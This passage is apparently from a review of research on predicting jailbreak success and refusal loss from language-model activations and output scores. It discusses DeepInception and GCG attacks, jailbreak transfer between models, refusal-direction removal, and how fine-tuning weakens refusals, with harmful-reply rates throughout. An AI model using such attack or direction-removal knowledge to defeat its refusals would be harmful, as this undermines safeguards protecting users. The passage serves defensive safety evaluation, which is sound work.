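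They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against three attacks, with 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 combinations. Each combination becomes a point on a plane. The horizontal axis uses the margin just before the first token, and the vertical axis uses the average margin during the reply. Because raw margins differ between models, they rescaled both:

position = (successful attacks − all harmful requests) / (harmless requests − all harmful requests)

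Position measures how far the average margin for successful attacks lies from the average for all harmful requests (0) towards the average for harmless requests in the same attack format (1). For Llama 3.1 8B under the DeepInception attack, the margin before the first token averaged 4.43 for all harmful requests and 6.50 for harmless ones. Successful attacks had a position of 0.35, which corresponds to an average margin of about 5.15.

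DeepInception succeeded at similar rates on Llama (55.0%) and Qwen 2.5 7B (58.3%), but Llama's point is at (0.35, 0.84) and Qwen's is at (0.14, 0.31). During the reply, the margins of successful attacks on Llama were close to those of harmless requests, while on Qwen they were closer to that of the average harmful request. Park and colleagues conclude that models can fail in different ways at the same success rate. The evidence from this pair is only suggestive, because Qwen's point was not reliably different from (0, 0) in their significance test.

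At nearly equal success rates, the largest separation is between DeepInception on Llama (55.0% success, vertical position 0.84) and GCG on Mistral (56.7%, −0.17). The Mistral value is negative because harmless requests in that combination had a lower average margin than harmful ones, which makes the denominator negative. It does not mean that successful attacks moved towards refusal. Their margins were above the harmful average in both cases, by about 0.7 on Llama and 0.1 on Mistral. Some of the distance between the two points therefore comes from the harmless reference and not from how the attacks succeeded.

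The position also shrinks as attacks succeed more often, because the formula's harmful average includes successful attacks. If every attack succeeded, the numerator would be zero. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the plane for attacks with intermediate success rates.

The time at which the margin crosses into refusal is more relevant for predicting individual outcomes. The margin usually crossed early in failed attacks and late or never in successful ones. Over all 720 requests, the time of the first crossing predicted success with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.771 for the average margin over the first five tokens and 0.748 for a simple check for refusal keywords. But these pooled figures mix combinations of model and attack with very different success rates. When the AUROC was calculated within each of the 12 combinations and then averaged, the crossing time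 scored 0.679 and the keyword check 0.702, so the crossing time had no advantage on average for a known model and attack.

### Where output scores and activations disagree

Park and colleagues also projected the activations during each reply onto a refusal direction from a middle layer. If both signals measure refusal, the projection should rise as the margin falls, so the two should be negatively correlated. In the first steps of the reply, the correlation was between −0.70 and −0.79 on Llama, and negative but weaker on Mistral and Gemma. On Qwen, it was positive for two of the three attacks.

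The next table shows how well each signal predicted success on each model, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, whole reply | 0.943 | 0.551 | 0.684 | 0.796 |
| Activations along the direction, whole reply | 0.874 | 0.728 | 0.905 | 0.797 |
| Margin, first five tokens | 0.883 | 0.574 | 0.634 | 0.683 |
| Logistic regression on activations, first five tokens | 0.855 | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.829 |

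The output scores were enough on Llama, but on Qwen the margin was barely better than chance, while the activations still carried useful information. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to their fixed list of English words, which may not match how Qwen expresses refusal. The direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, so it may partly reflect the subject of the request instead of refusal.

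The outcomes themselves can be uncertain. In the same study, two human raters examined 240 replies and, after settling their disagreements, called 108 ambiguous or only partly compliant. Llama Guard's labels matched theirs on 102 of the 132 clear cases. The sample deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges had disagreed, so Llama Guard's error rate on ordinary replies is probably lower. Such errors still limit how high any outcome AUROC can go, and they can favour a signal that makes the same mistakes as the judge.

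### Stopping a reply early

Park and colleagues used the crossing time to decide when to block a reply. If refusal words have not overtaken compliance words within the first five tokens, software stops the reply and substitutes a standard refusal. With this rule, the overall attack success rate fell from 39.6% to 13.1%.

This average combines very different results. On Mistral, the rule cut the success rate of DeepInception from 80.0% to zero, but that of GCG only from 56.7% to 53.3%. For the third attack, which takes place over several turns of conversation, the rule made no difference on any of the four models.

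The rule stops a reply unless refusal words overtake compliance words early, and it stopped none of the replies to plain harmless questions. Refusal words must therefore have overtaken compliance words early in every one of those replies, which is surprising because they should stay behind in a helpful answer. This means a crossing can't by itself show that the model is refusing. The margin also averaged below zero for harmless requests in the GCG format on three of the four models, which supports this conclusion.

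The rule stopped 46.0% of replies to harmless requests written in an attack format. A stricter version, which also required a sufficiently low margin before the first token, reduced false alarms to 12.6% but lowered the attack success rate only to about 22.5%. On Mistral, it still stopped 44.4% of replies to the harmless requests. The rule thus responds partly to a prompt's format, much as scores in prompt-classification studies respond to the prompt's source.

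### Refusals that a harmless rewording would break

These studies use a prompt, or the start of the model's reply, to predict the result of that same prompt. A developer looking for fragile refusals has to predict, from the original request alone, whether the model would still refuse after a harmless change in wording, and none of these papers tests that.

The closest result concerns the 95 harmful requests that Llama did not answer harmfully in plain form. When wrapped, 23 of them succeeded. Luo and colleagues ranked the 95 requests by the score of the wrapped prompt, with an AUROC of 0.254, but a developer would have that score only after someone had written the wrapper. Ranking by the change in score between the plain and wrapped versions gave 0.421, not far from the 0.5 expected by chance. A wrapper is also an attempt to defeat the refusal, and a signal that responds to such attempts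 may not respond to an ordinary paraphrase.

In a separate test, Luo and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, and the AUROC for harmful intent fell from 0.985 to 0.858. They checked whether the score still detected harmful requests, but did not examine whether the model's replies changed.

A direct test would need more requests than these studies used. In the rewording study by Zhou and colleagues, the reply changed from safe to unsafe for only 20 to 48 of the 370 requests, depending on the model. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, which had 27 successes, the interval around the main AUROC was more than 0.2 wide. A test on 370 requests might therefore detect a strong signal, but would probably be too small to show that activations predict these failures better than the text of the request does.

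## Comparisons between models

A developer choosing between several models, or deciding whether to release a compressed version of one, needs a score for each model rather than for each prompt. Researchers test such a score by using it to rank a set of models, then comparing that ranking with one based on measured attack success rate. They often report the agreement as Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and close to 0 on average for unrelated ones.

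In these studies the sample size is the number of models. Thousands of prompts can make the measurement for each model more precise, but a study of six models still has only six data points to compare, and fewer independent ones if some of the models were trained from the same starting weights.

### N-GLARE

In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) rate a model without generating any text. They run it on stored conversations and record its activations just before each of the assistant's replies. They average the activations within the lower, middle and upper layers, which gives three trajectories per conversation, each with one point per turn. They use four kinds of conversation: harmless ones, jailbreaks, the same jailbreaks with a stock refusal in place of the assistant's replies, and plain harmful requests that the user repeats.

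They then fit a flat subspace to the activations from harmless conversations, using the directions in which those activations vary most. The part of an activation that lies outside this subspace points straight away from it. The turning angle is the angle between that part and the trajectory's next step. Suppose the harmless subspace is the horizontal axis and an activation is at (3, 1), so the part outside is (0, 1). A step to (4, 2) moves away from the axis (45°), a step to (4, 1) runs parallel to it (90°), and a step to (4, 0) returns to it (135°).

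Lin and colleagues cut each trajectory into slices by the share of its length covered so far. Within each slice, they compare the distributions of angles, P and Q, for two kinds of conversation, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For example, if we only count whether angles are above or below 90°, and 80% of the steps in jailbreaks have angles below 90° compared with 20% in harmless conversations, the divergence is 0.28.

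A model's final score is the average of two ratios. The first is the total divergence between jailbreaks and harmless conversations, divided by the total divergence between plain harmful requests and harmless conversations. The second is the lowest divergence between jailbreaks and their refusing versions along the trajectory, divided by the highest. Lin and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign of a safer model.

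The ratio with plain requests in the denominator can rank the wrong model higher. If one model's divergence from harmless conversations is 0.6 for jailbreaks and 0.9 for plain requests, its ratio is 0.67. A second model with a divergence of only 0.3 for each has a ratio of 1, although it separates both kinds of harmful conversation from harmless ones less clearly.

### How well N-GLARE's ranking agrees with attacks

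Lin and colleagues report that, in experiments on more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies, their activation-based ranking agrees strongly with the ranking from the attacks. They say τ falls slightly as they include more models but remains high. The appendix lists both ratios and the attack results for individual models. In a rough check on 34 of the 36 models listed, the average of the two ratios and the table's overall safety score give a τ of about 0.12. Unrelated rankings of 34 models would give a value at least that far from zero about a third of the time. Llama 3 8B, for instance, has the lowest activation-based score of the 34 but the third-highest safety score. The published plots may be based on a slightly different calculation, but a small difference in method would not explain the gap between 0.12 and strong agreement.

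Agreement is better within the Qwen2.5 family, where the same check gives a τ of 0.62 across seven models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. However, larger Qwen2.5 models also tend to be safer, and ranking the seven by size alone gives a τ of 0.90.

None of the 36 models is labelled as having had its safety training removed, so the value of 0.12 already measures agreement without such models. Models without safety training do appear in some of the paper's most striking comparisons. One tested whether a classifier could use activations to distinguish the start, middle and end of a jailbreak. It scored between 0.85 and 0.97 on Llama models with safety training, and about 0.33 after the researchers had removed it. This drop is hard to interpret because guessing among three stages would give 0.33, but the paper reports the result for pairs of stages, where guessing should give 0.5. Even if the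 contrast is real, detecting that a model has lost its safety training is much easier than ranking models that still have it.

The 36 models also provide fewer than 36 independent tests. They fall into about nine families by the origin of their weights, and 26 descend from Qwen, Llama or Gemma models. For example, four of the DeepSeek models on the list are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained further.

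The choice of conversations affects the ranking too. Lin and colleagues ranked the models using each of four collections of jailbreaks. The rankings agreed at an average τ of 0.54, so about 23% of pairs of models changed order from one collection to another. A score that changes this much can't agree closely with attack results for every collection.

The claim that N-GLARE needs less than 1% of the tokens used by the comparison method depends on counting one pass through a conversation as a single token, however long the conversation is. The comparison method's count includes all the text that an attacking model, the tested model and a judge produce. Reading a prompt is much faster than generating a reply of the same length, so N-GLARE does save time, and the researchers also report a runtime below 1% of the comparison method's. But they use stored attacks for N-GLARE and generate new ones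 for the comparison. Sending the stored attacks to the model and judging its replies would be a fairer baseline and would take less computation than generating new attacks.

### Danger recognition and quantization

A simpler score measures how well a model separates dangerous requests from harmless ones before it replies. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) computes this score with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced the same year. Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens converts an activation from an earlier layer into scores for tokens. It first multiplies the activation by a matrix, averaged over 100 ordinary texts, that approximates how small changes at that layer affect the last layer.

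At each layer, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring tokens at the last position of the prompt and counted how many were on a fixed list of 170 safety words, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot". They then added up the counts over all layers. The model's score, SafetyAUC, is the AUROC for using this total to distinguish 313 dangerous requests from StrongREJECT from 320 harmless requests with alarming wording. Each model also answered the dangerous requests, and a separate grader rated the replies. The table shows the results at full precision and how they changed when the researchers stored the weights in 4 bits.

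| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful replies | Change in SafetyAUC at 4 bits | Harmful replies at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | −0.006 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL (extra safety training) | 0.976 | 34.5% | +0.003 | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 0.000 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | −0.004 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | −0.041 | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% | +0.086 | 87.5% |

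Across the six models, τ is 0.33, where a positive value means that models with a higher SafetyAUC tend to give fewer harmful replies. Without the model whose refusal direction had been removed, τ is exactly 0. The top four SafetyAUC scores are within 0.006 of one another and their confidence intervals overlap, so their order means little, but those models' rates of harmful replies range from 2.2% to 34.5%. Five of the six models belong to the Qwen3 family, and three of those are versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model. The confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they don't measure how well the results would generalize to other models.

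The SafeRL model accounts for much of the disagreement, for which Prosvirnin and colleagues give two incompatible explanations. They suggest that the grader mislabels the model's replies as harmful because Qwen trained it to offer a safe alternative instead of a flat refusal. They also cite it as an example of a model that detects danger but still discloses harmful information. Human ratings of a sample of its replies would show which explanation is right.

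The score may measure refusal as well as recognition. Its list of safety words includes "cannot" and "apologize", which are typical of refusals, and it is measured at the end of the prompt, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations cluster by whether the model refuses. Removing the refusal direction could therefore lower SafetyAUC by suppressing refusal words, even if the model still represents the request as dangerous.

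Storing the weights in 8 bits changed SafetyAUC by no more than 0.011 in any model. At 4 bits, SafetyAUC fell most in Qwen3 1.7B, but the rate of harmful replies did not rise in that model or any other. The researchers also track a second AUROC, based on words of compliance such as "sure" and "step". At 4 bits, this measure shifted towards dangerous requests in all three standard Qwen3 models. The researchers recommend holding back a compressed model if either measure worsens significantly, because internal damage might show before behaviour changes. That is possible, but in these results no internal decline preceded a rise in harmful replies. The requests were also in plain form, so the compressed models might still have been easier to jailbreak.

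### Similar models and shared attacks

Comparing activations between models can also help predict whether an attack on one model will work on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and had every model answer each of the 10,329 resulting prompts ten times.

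Activations from different models have different numbers of entries and no common axes, so the researchers compared neighbourhoods instead of positions. They ran each model on 10,000 harmless instructions, took the activation for each instruction four-fifths of the way through the layers, and found its 100 nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links found in both models, divided by the number found in at least one. If two models share half of each instruction's neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

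To measure transfer, they defined a prompt's strength on one model as the average harm score of its ten replies. They then used AUROC to measure how well this strength predicted whether at least one of the other model's ten replies would score 0.5 or higher. They averaged the AUROC over both directions to get one value for each pair of models. Pairs with high similarity never had weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer.

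The paper counts 380 pairs, but both measures give the same value in either direction, so only 190 pairs are distinct. In 57 of these, both models come from the same family, and such models often share training data or even weights. That common origin could explain both their similar activations and their shared weaknesses. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, and three of them are successive versions of Llama 70B.

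Angell and colleagues changed the similarity between models directly. They trained a model from one family to imitate another family's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, and included the first model's own refusals in the training data so that it would keep refusing. In one of three such experiments, similarity between Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, attacks that were strong against the imitating model became more successful against the model it had imitated.

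The imitation result is better evidence than the correlation, although training one model to imitate another changes much more than their measured similarity. The training might also have made the imitating model harder to attack, so that only the most powerful prompts still counted as strong on it. Those prompts would tend to work better on any model. Testing them on a third, unrelated model would help show whether the result comes from the similarity between the models or from the strength of the prompts.

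A developer can use the similarity between two models to decide whether attacks known to work on one are worth testing on the other. Similarity doesn't show how safe either model is, since two similar models could both resist nearly every attack.

### Predicting susceptibility from replies

Models can be compared by their replies alone, without access to their activations. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected replies from 82 models by 24 providers and turned each reply into a vector with a separate text-embedding model. Models that give similar replies to the same prompts are close together on the resulting map. They use a new model's position on the map to predict its attack success rate from the rates of models they have already tested.

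The researchers used the 79 models with complete data. They repeatedly split these models at random into 50 with known success rates and 29 whose rates were to be predicted, and measured the true rates on 2,622 attack prompts. One task was to identify the most susceptible quarter of models, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC is high if the most susceptible models come first in the predicted order, and guessing would score about 0.25.

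With 5 prompts per model, the map scored 0.67, while counting successful attacks among those 5 replies scored 0.59. With 50 prompts, the map scored 0.87, and a weighted average of the map's prediction and the direct count scored 0.94. In that average, the direct count had 84% of the weight, and the map reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by only 0.003. The map is therefore most useful when there are very few replies. A Rasch model, a standard statistical model that accounts for how difficult each prompt is, beat the map alone with 10 or more prompts, but combining all three methods gave the lowest error.

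These results also depend partly on similarities between related models. A random split can leave models closely related to a test model among the 50 known ones, such as the three versions of GPT-4o in the collection. However, the combined prediction beat the average for the same provider with 5 or more prompts, so it uses more than the provider's identity. In a separate test on 100 versions of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their system prompts, the AUPRC with 50 prompts was 0.86, so the method can work without differences in weights.

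The main measure was lenient. It counted a reply as a successful attack if it was at least ten characters long and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. A language model judged a subset of the replies more strictly, but the success rates from the two methods correlated at 0.86 across models.

Helm and colleagues set a high baseline for any score that needs activations. Lin and colleagues compared the resources their method uses with those of a full red-teaming exercise, but a developer can get a good estimate of a model's relative susceptibility from 50 short replies. Anyone with the weights needed to compute activations can also generate those replies.

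Access to a model's internal states could still improve predictions when failures are rare. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 50 replies has only a 5% chance of including one, and a change in activations might reveal the problem sooner. To test this, researchers could add an activation-based score to a prediction based on 50 replies and check whether it reduces the error for model families not used in the fitting. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Prosvirnin and colleagues made this comparison.

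### Ranking models and ranking prompts

A score that ranks models perfectly may still be useless for finding a model's fragile refusals. The numbers in this table are invented. Each model receives three harmful requests, and a higher score is supposed to mean a safer response.

| Model (invented) | Scores for three requests | Chance of a harmful reply to each | Average score | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
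| A | 9, 8, 7 | 15%, 10%, 5% | 8 | 10% |
| B | 6, 5, 4 | 35%, 30%, 25% | 5 | 30% |
| C | 3, 2, 1 | 55%, 50%, 45% | 2 | 50% |

The average scores put the models in the right order, so τ is 1. But within each model, the request with the highest score is the most likely to get a harmful reply. A developer who used the score to choose a model would correctly pick A. However, if they then checked A's lowest-scoring refusals for weaknesses, they would start with the most reliable one.

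Pooling the nine requests would hide the score's failure within each model. Of the 36 pairs they form, the score correctly orders all 27 that combine requests to different models and gets all 9 within a model wrong, so its overall success rate is 75%. Luo and colleagues found a reversed ranking in practice, among wrapped harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B.

A score might rank requests correctly within every model but have a different baseline in each, because models phrase refusals differently. Prosvirnin and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B had more of their compliance words on dangerous requests than on harmless ones, although it refused 96% of the dangerous requests. The researchers attribute this to the model's polite way of refusing, and advise against comparing absolute levels of their combined safety-and-compliance measure between models.

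The data would also allow a test within each model, because they include a count of safety words and a graded reply for each of the 313 dangerous requests. Gemma gave only about 7 harmful replies, too few for a reliable AUROC, but Qwen3 1.7B gave about 64 and the SafeRL model about 108. If requests with lower counts were more likely to get harmful replies from both of the latter models, the count would be useful for comparing individual requests as well as models. The test could also be repeated on a single model at different points in its training, which would avoid interference from differences in phrasing between model families.

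## Comparisons before and after further training

People often train a finished chat model further, for example on legal documents or a company's own code. This fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. Averaged over the six possible orders, the model gave harmful replies to 33.5% of 240 harmful requests after training, up from 5.8% before.

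A developer can find lost refusals by repeating the safety tests after every round of training. Comparing activations might take less work. The developer runs a fixed set of prompts through the model before and after training and measures how much the activations have changed, which researchers call drift. But training is supposed to change a model, so the developer needs a measure that responds specifically to lost refusals.

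### Four measures of drift

Mean displacement is the average distance between each prompt's activations before and after training. It includes all movement, even a shift that all prompts share.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the prompts' activations lie relative to one another. Let X and Y contain the activations before and after training, with one row per prompt, and subtract each set's average from its rows. The linear version of CKA is

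CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two arrangements match. CKA ignores a shift that all activations share, a rotation or reflection of the whole set, and a uniform change in size. It also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so a change in a direction with little variation hardly affects it.

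To compute Procrustes distance, researchers rotate or reflect one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measure the remaining mismatch. They usually centre and rescale both sets first. The distance is then unaffected by the same changes as CKA, but it gives more weight than CKA does to directions with little variation.

The fourth measure uses a table of distances between every pair of prompts. Researchers make one table before training and one after, and define drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between them. If the tables contain cosine distances, which depend only on angles, drift is not affected by rotations, reflections, uniform changes in size or anything else that keeps the distances in the same order. Adding the same vector to every activation does affect it, because this changes the angles between them.

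In an invented example, two harmful requests have activations at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two harmless ones have activations at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The table shows how each measure responds to three changes.

| Change | Mean displacement | 1 − CKA | Procrustes distance | Distance-table drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation moves by (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Harmful and harmless requests trade places | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
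| The gap between the two groups shrinks from 6 to 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Trading places could make the model refuse the harmless requests and answer the harmful ones. This would happen if later layers use the first coordinate to determine whether the model refuses, and those layers stay the same. Three of the four measures are zero for this change because it is a reflection. The fourth, mean displacement, is above zero, but it is smallest for the shrinking gap, which could also weaken refusals, and larger for the shared shift, which might have no effect.

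### Drift between base and chat models

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared 23 pairs of models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. All but one pair consisted of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The prompts were 200 harmless facts, descriptions, instructions and conversational remarks. Average drift was 25.1% by distance tables and 12.9% by CKA. The two measures differed most for the Llama pairs, at 34.0% and 6.5% respectively.

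Raju concludes that distance tables are about twice as sensitive as CKA, but the two percentages are on different scales. In the invented example, the shrinking gap produces a larger value for CKA than for distance tables, but this does not make CKA the better detector.

The explanation for the gap is also doubtful. Raju attributes it to CKA's insensitivity to rotations, but the drift formula compares cosine distances, which rotations don't change either. A shift shared by the activations for all prompts could explain part of the gap, and the procedure may have created one. Raju applied a chat template wherever a model had one and averaged the activations over all tokens. If only the instruction-tuned model in a pair had a template, it received extra tokens that the other model didn't, and those tokens were similar for every prompt.

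The remaining pair, Pythia 1B and a version trained on deduplicated data, serves as a baseline because neither model had instruction tuning. The drift between them, measured by distance tables, was 10.6%, almost the same as the 10.9% for Qwen2 0.5B and its chat version. Drift of this size is therefore weak evidence of what kind of training a model has had.

These comparisons don't show whether drift is harmful. Instruction tuning often teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so a chat model can be safer than its base model even when the drift between them is large.

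### Drift and false alarms

Raju did compare drift with performance in other experiments. One added increasing random noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and measured the loss of accuracy on SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify sentences as positive or negative. Drift correlated with this loss at 0.927 when measured with distance tables, 0.937 with CKA and 0.935 with Procrustes distance. On 15 language models, the three values were between 0.903 and 0.915. All three measures therefore tracked performance about equally well. The test was easy to pass because more noise increases drift and lowers accuracy, so almost any quantity that grows with noise would correlate well.

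In this study, a false alarm means that a measure indicates drift even though accuracy has fallen by less than 1%. Raju made small changes to the weights. Across 124 cases with accuracy losses below 1%, the plotted false-alarm rate was 6.5% for distance tables and 38.7% for Procrustes distance. The paper's text gives these rates as 7.3% and 44%, and also gives 7.3% for CKA.

Much of this difference may come from the choice of threshold. At one noise level in the embedding experiment, accuracy had fallen by only 0.4%, while distance-table drift was 5.4% and Procrustes distance was 15.4%. If both measures had a 5% threshold, Procrustes distance would trigger an alarm much earlier, but if its threshold were 15%, the two alarms would nearly coincide.

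AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold. For detecting damage from the weight changes, it was 0.990 for distance tables, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, distance tables caught 90.2% of cases and Procrustes distance caught 85.4%. The advantage of distance tables is therefore much smaller than it appears from the false-alarm rates. This advantage may not carry over to refusals, since the experiments measured sentiment classification.

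### Steerability as a loss of probe accuracy

Raju also tested whether geometry predicts how easily developers can steer a model. One score compares the distance table for a set of sentences with an ideal table, in which sentences with the same label are close and sentences with different labels are far apart. Across 69 embedding models on artificial sentences about sentiment, this score correlated with steerability at 0.89. Across 35 models, the correlation was 0.96 on SST-2 and 0.97 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

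The other score needs no labels. It splits the entries of each embedding at random into two halves, makes a distance table from each half, and measures how well the tables agree. Its correlation with steerability was 0.77 on the artificial sentences but only about 0.10 on SST-2, where a representation can be consistent overall without being organised by sentiment.

Raju trained a logistic regression on some embeddings, shifted others along the regression's own direction, and used the largest loss of accuracy as the measure of "steerability." This is a narrow meaning of the term, since no model generated any text. Suppose the regression is right 95% of the time on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. A large shift puts every sentence on the same side of the boundary, so accuracy falls to 50%, a loss of 45 points. If the regression were right only 60% of the time, it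 could lose at most about 10 points.

Models that separate the two classes well therefore get high steerability partly because of how steerability is measured. The Fisher discriminant, a standard measure of class separation, correlated with steerability at 0.89, 0.89 and 0.95 in the three tests. After adjusting for it and another separation measure, Raju still found correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 for the label-based score. The adjustment did not include the regression's starting accuracy, which limits how far that accuracy can fall.

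The label-free score failed, so monitoring refusals probably requires a measure that uses harmful and harmless prompts, rather than one that checks only whether the activations are consistent.

### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) used such prompts to study guard models, classifiers that screen requests before another model answers them. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions. They also trained a second version of each with a penalty for moving activations along 32 directions computed from the original model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

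The table gives their results for the last layer. Displacement measures only movement along those 32 directions. The Fisher score is the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations, divided by the sum of the two groups' spreads.

| Guard model | Version | Refusals | Displacement | CKA with original | Fisher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | Original | 85% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
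| | Fine-tuned | 0% | 48.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Fine-tuned with penalty | 75% | 30.4 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| WildGuard | Original | 35% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | Fine-tuned | 5% | 17.2 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| | Fine-tuned with penalty | 20% | 17.2 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Original | 5% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| | Fine-tuned | 15% | 46.0 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| | Fine-tuned with penalty | 25% | 38.0 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

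Displacement was a poor guide to refusals. WildGuard had the smallest displacement of the three fine-tuned models, but its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%. With the penalty, Granite Guardian still had a large displacement, but the relations between its activations for different inputs were almost the same as in the original (a CKA of 0.98), and it kept most of its refusals. Displacements are also hard to compare between models, because typical activations may be longer in one model than in another.

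Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety more reliably. Granite Guardian's results fit this conclusion, but WildGuard's and Llama Guard's don't. WildGuard's Fisher score rose while its refusals fell. Fine-tuned WildGuard and Llama Guard both had a CKA of 0.83, but refusals fell in WildGuard and rose in Llama Guard. The distance between the average harmful and harmless activations shrank by 28% in WildGuard, which matches its loss of refusals, but it also shrank by 19% in Llama Guard, even though refusals rose.

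Even Granite Guardian is a weak test, because its collapse was complete. The distance between the harmful and harmless averages was zero, as was the CKA, which suggests that the last layer no longer distinguished between prompts. None of its replies refused or gave harmful help. The model may have broken down generally, or there may even have been a numerical error, and reading a few replies would have revealed the problem. WildGuard's partial loss is closer to what a developer would need geometry to detect.

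The behavioural measurements are also limited. Hossain and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords in replies to only 20 harmful prompts. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one, and Llama Guard from one to three. Guard models are built to classify requests, and 90% of the original Llama Guard's replies counted as neither refusal nor compliance. When WildGuard was tested on four benchmarks, the attack success rate was 9.2% for the original model, 17.1% after fine-tuning and 3.6% with the penalty. By that measure, the penalised version is safer than the original, although it refused fewer of the 20 prompts.

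### Similarity to the original refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a more specific measure on chat models. After each round of fine-tuning, they recomputed the refusal direction and took its cosine similarity to the original. If losing the original direction causes a model to stop refusing harmful requests, training that preserves the direction should lead to fewer harmful replies.

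The experiment compared plain fine-tuning with three kinds of replay, which mixes earlier examples into the new training data. Each task had 5,000 examples of its own and 500 replay examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. Supervised replay trained the model to produce these replies, distillation trained it to match the original model's logits on the same text, and the third kind combined both methods.

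The table shows results after training on all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The last column is the share of harmless but alarming requests that the model refused.

| Model | Further training | Similarity to original direction | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| | Plain | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| | Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
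| | Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| | Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 1.000 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| | Plain | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| | Supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| | Distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| | Both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 72.3% |

On Mistral, plain fine-tuning and supervised replay turned the direction by almost the same angle, about 43° and 44°, but the model gave harmful replies to 69.6% of requests after plain fine-tuning and 1.0% after supervised replay. A small angle is no more informative about safety on this model. When the researchers combined supervised replay with distillation, the direction turned by only 16°, but harmful replies fell from 52.1% to 7.1%.

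On Llama, similarity tracks harmful replies more closely if we leave out supervised replay. Plain fine-tuning lowered the similarity and greatly increased harmful replies, while distillation kept both close to their original values. A developer who knows that the new training data contain no refusals could reasonably treat a turned direction as a reason to test the model again. The angle still wouldn't show how much safety was lost, because plain fine-tuning turned Mistral's direction further than Llama's but raised harmful replies by only 17.5 percentage points on Mistral, compared with 32.5 on Llama.

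Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured the direction's length before scaling, which is the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Plain fine-tuning shortened it more than supervised replay did on both models. On Mistral, it fell from 2.89 to 2.08 with plain fine-tuning and to 2.44 with supervised replay. So ranking by length at least puts these two versions in the right order. But the length was nearly the same after distillation (2.92) and the combined method (2.85), although the distilled model gave harmful replies more than six times as often as the combined one.

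The effect of a task also depended on what the model had learned before it. Harmful replies rose from 5.8% to only 10.4% when Llama trained on science questions first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when it trained on them last. Drift measured on a single task would therefore be a poor estimate of the risk from a longer sequence of tasks.

### Direction removal after replay

The researchers then removed each trained model's recomputed direction and counted the remaining refusals on 60 harmful prompts. On Llama, removal eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. On Mistral, the figures were 32% and 19%. A smaller experiment on Gemma 2 9B gave 59% and 15%.

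This tests robustness to only one attack, and the result doesn't show that Llama's refusals came to depend on many directions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that a different single direction, or the same method at another layer, might still remove the refusals.

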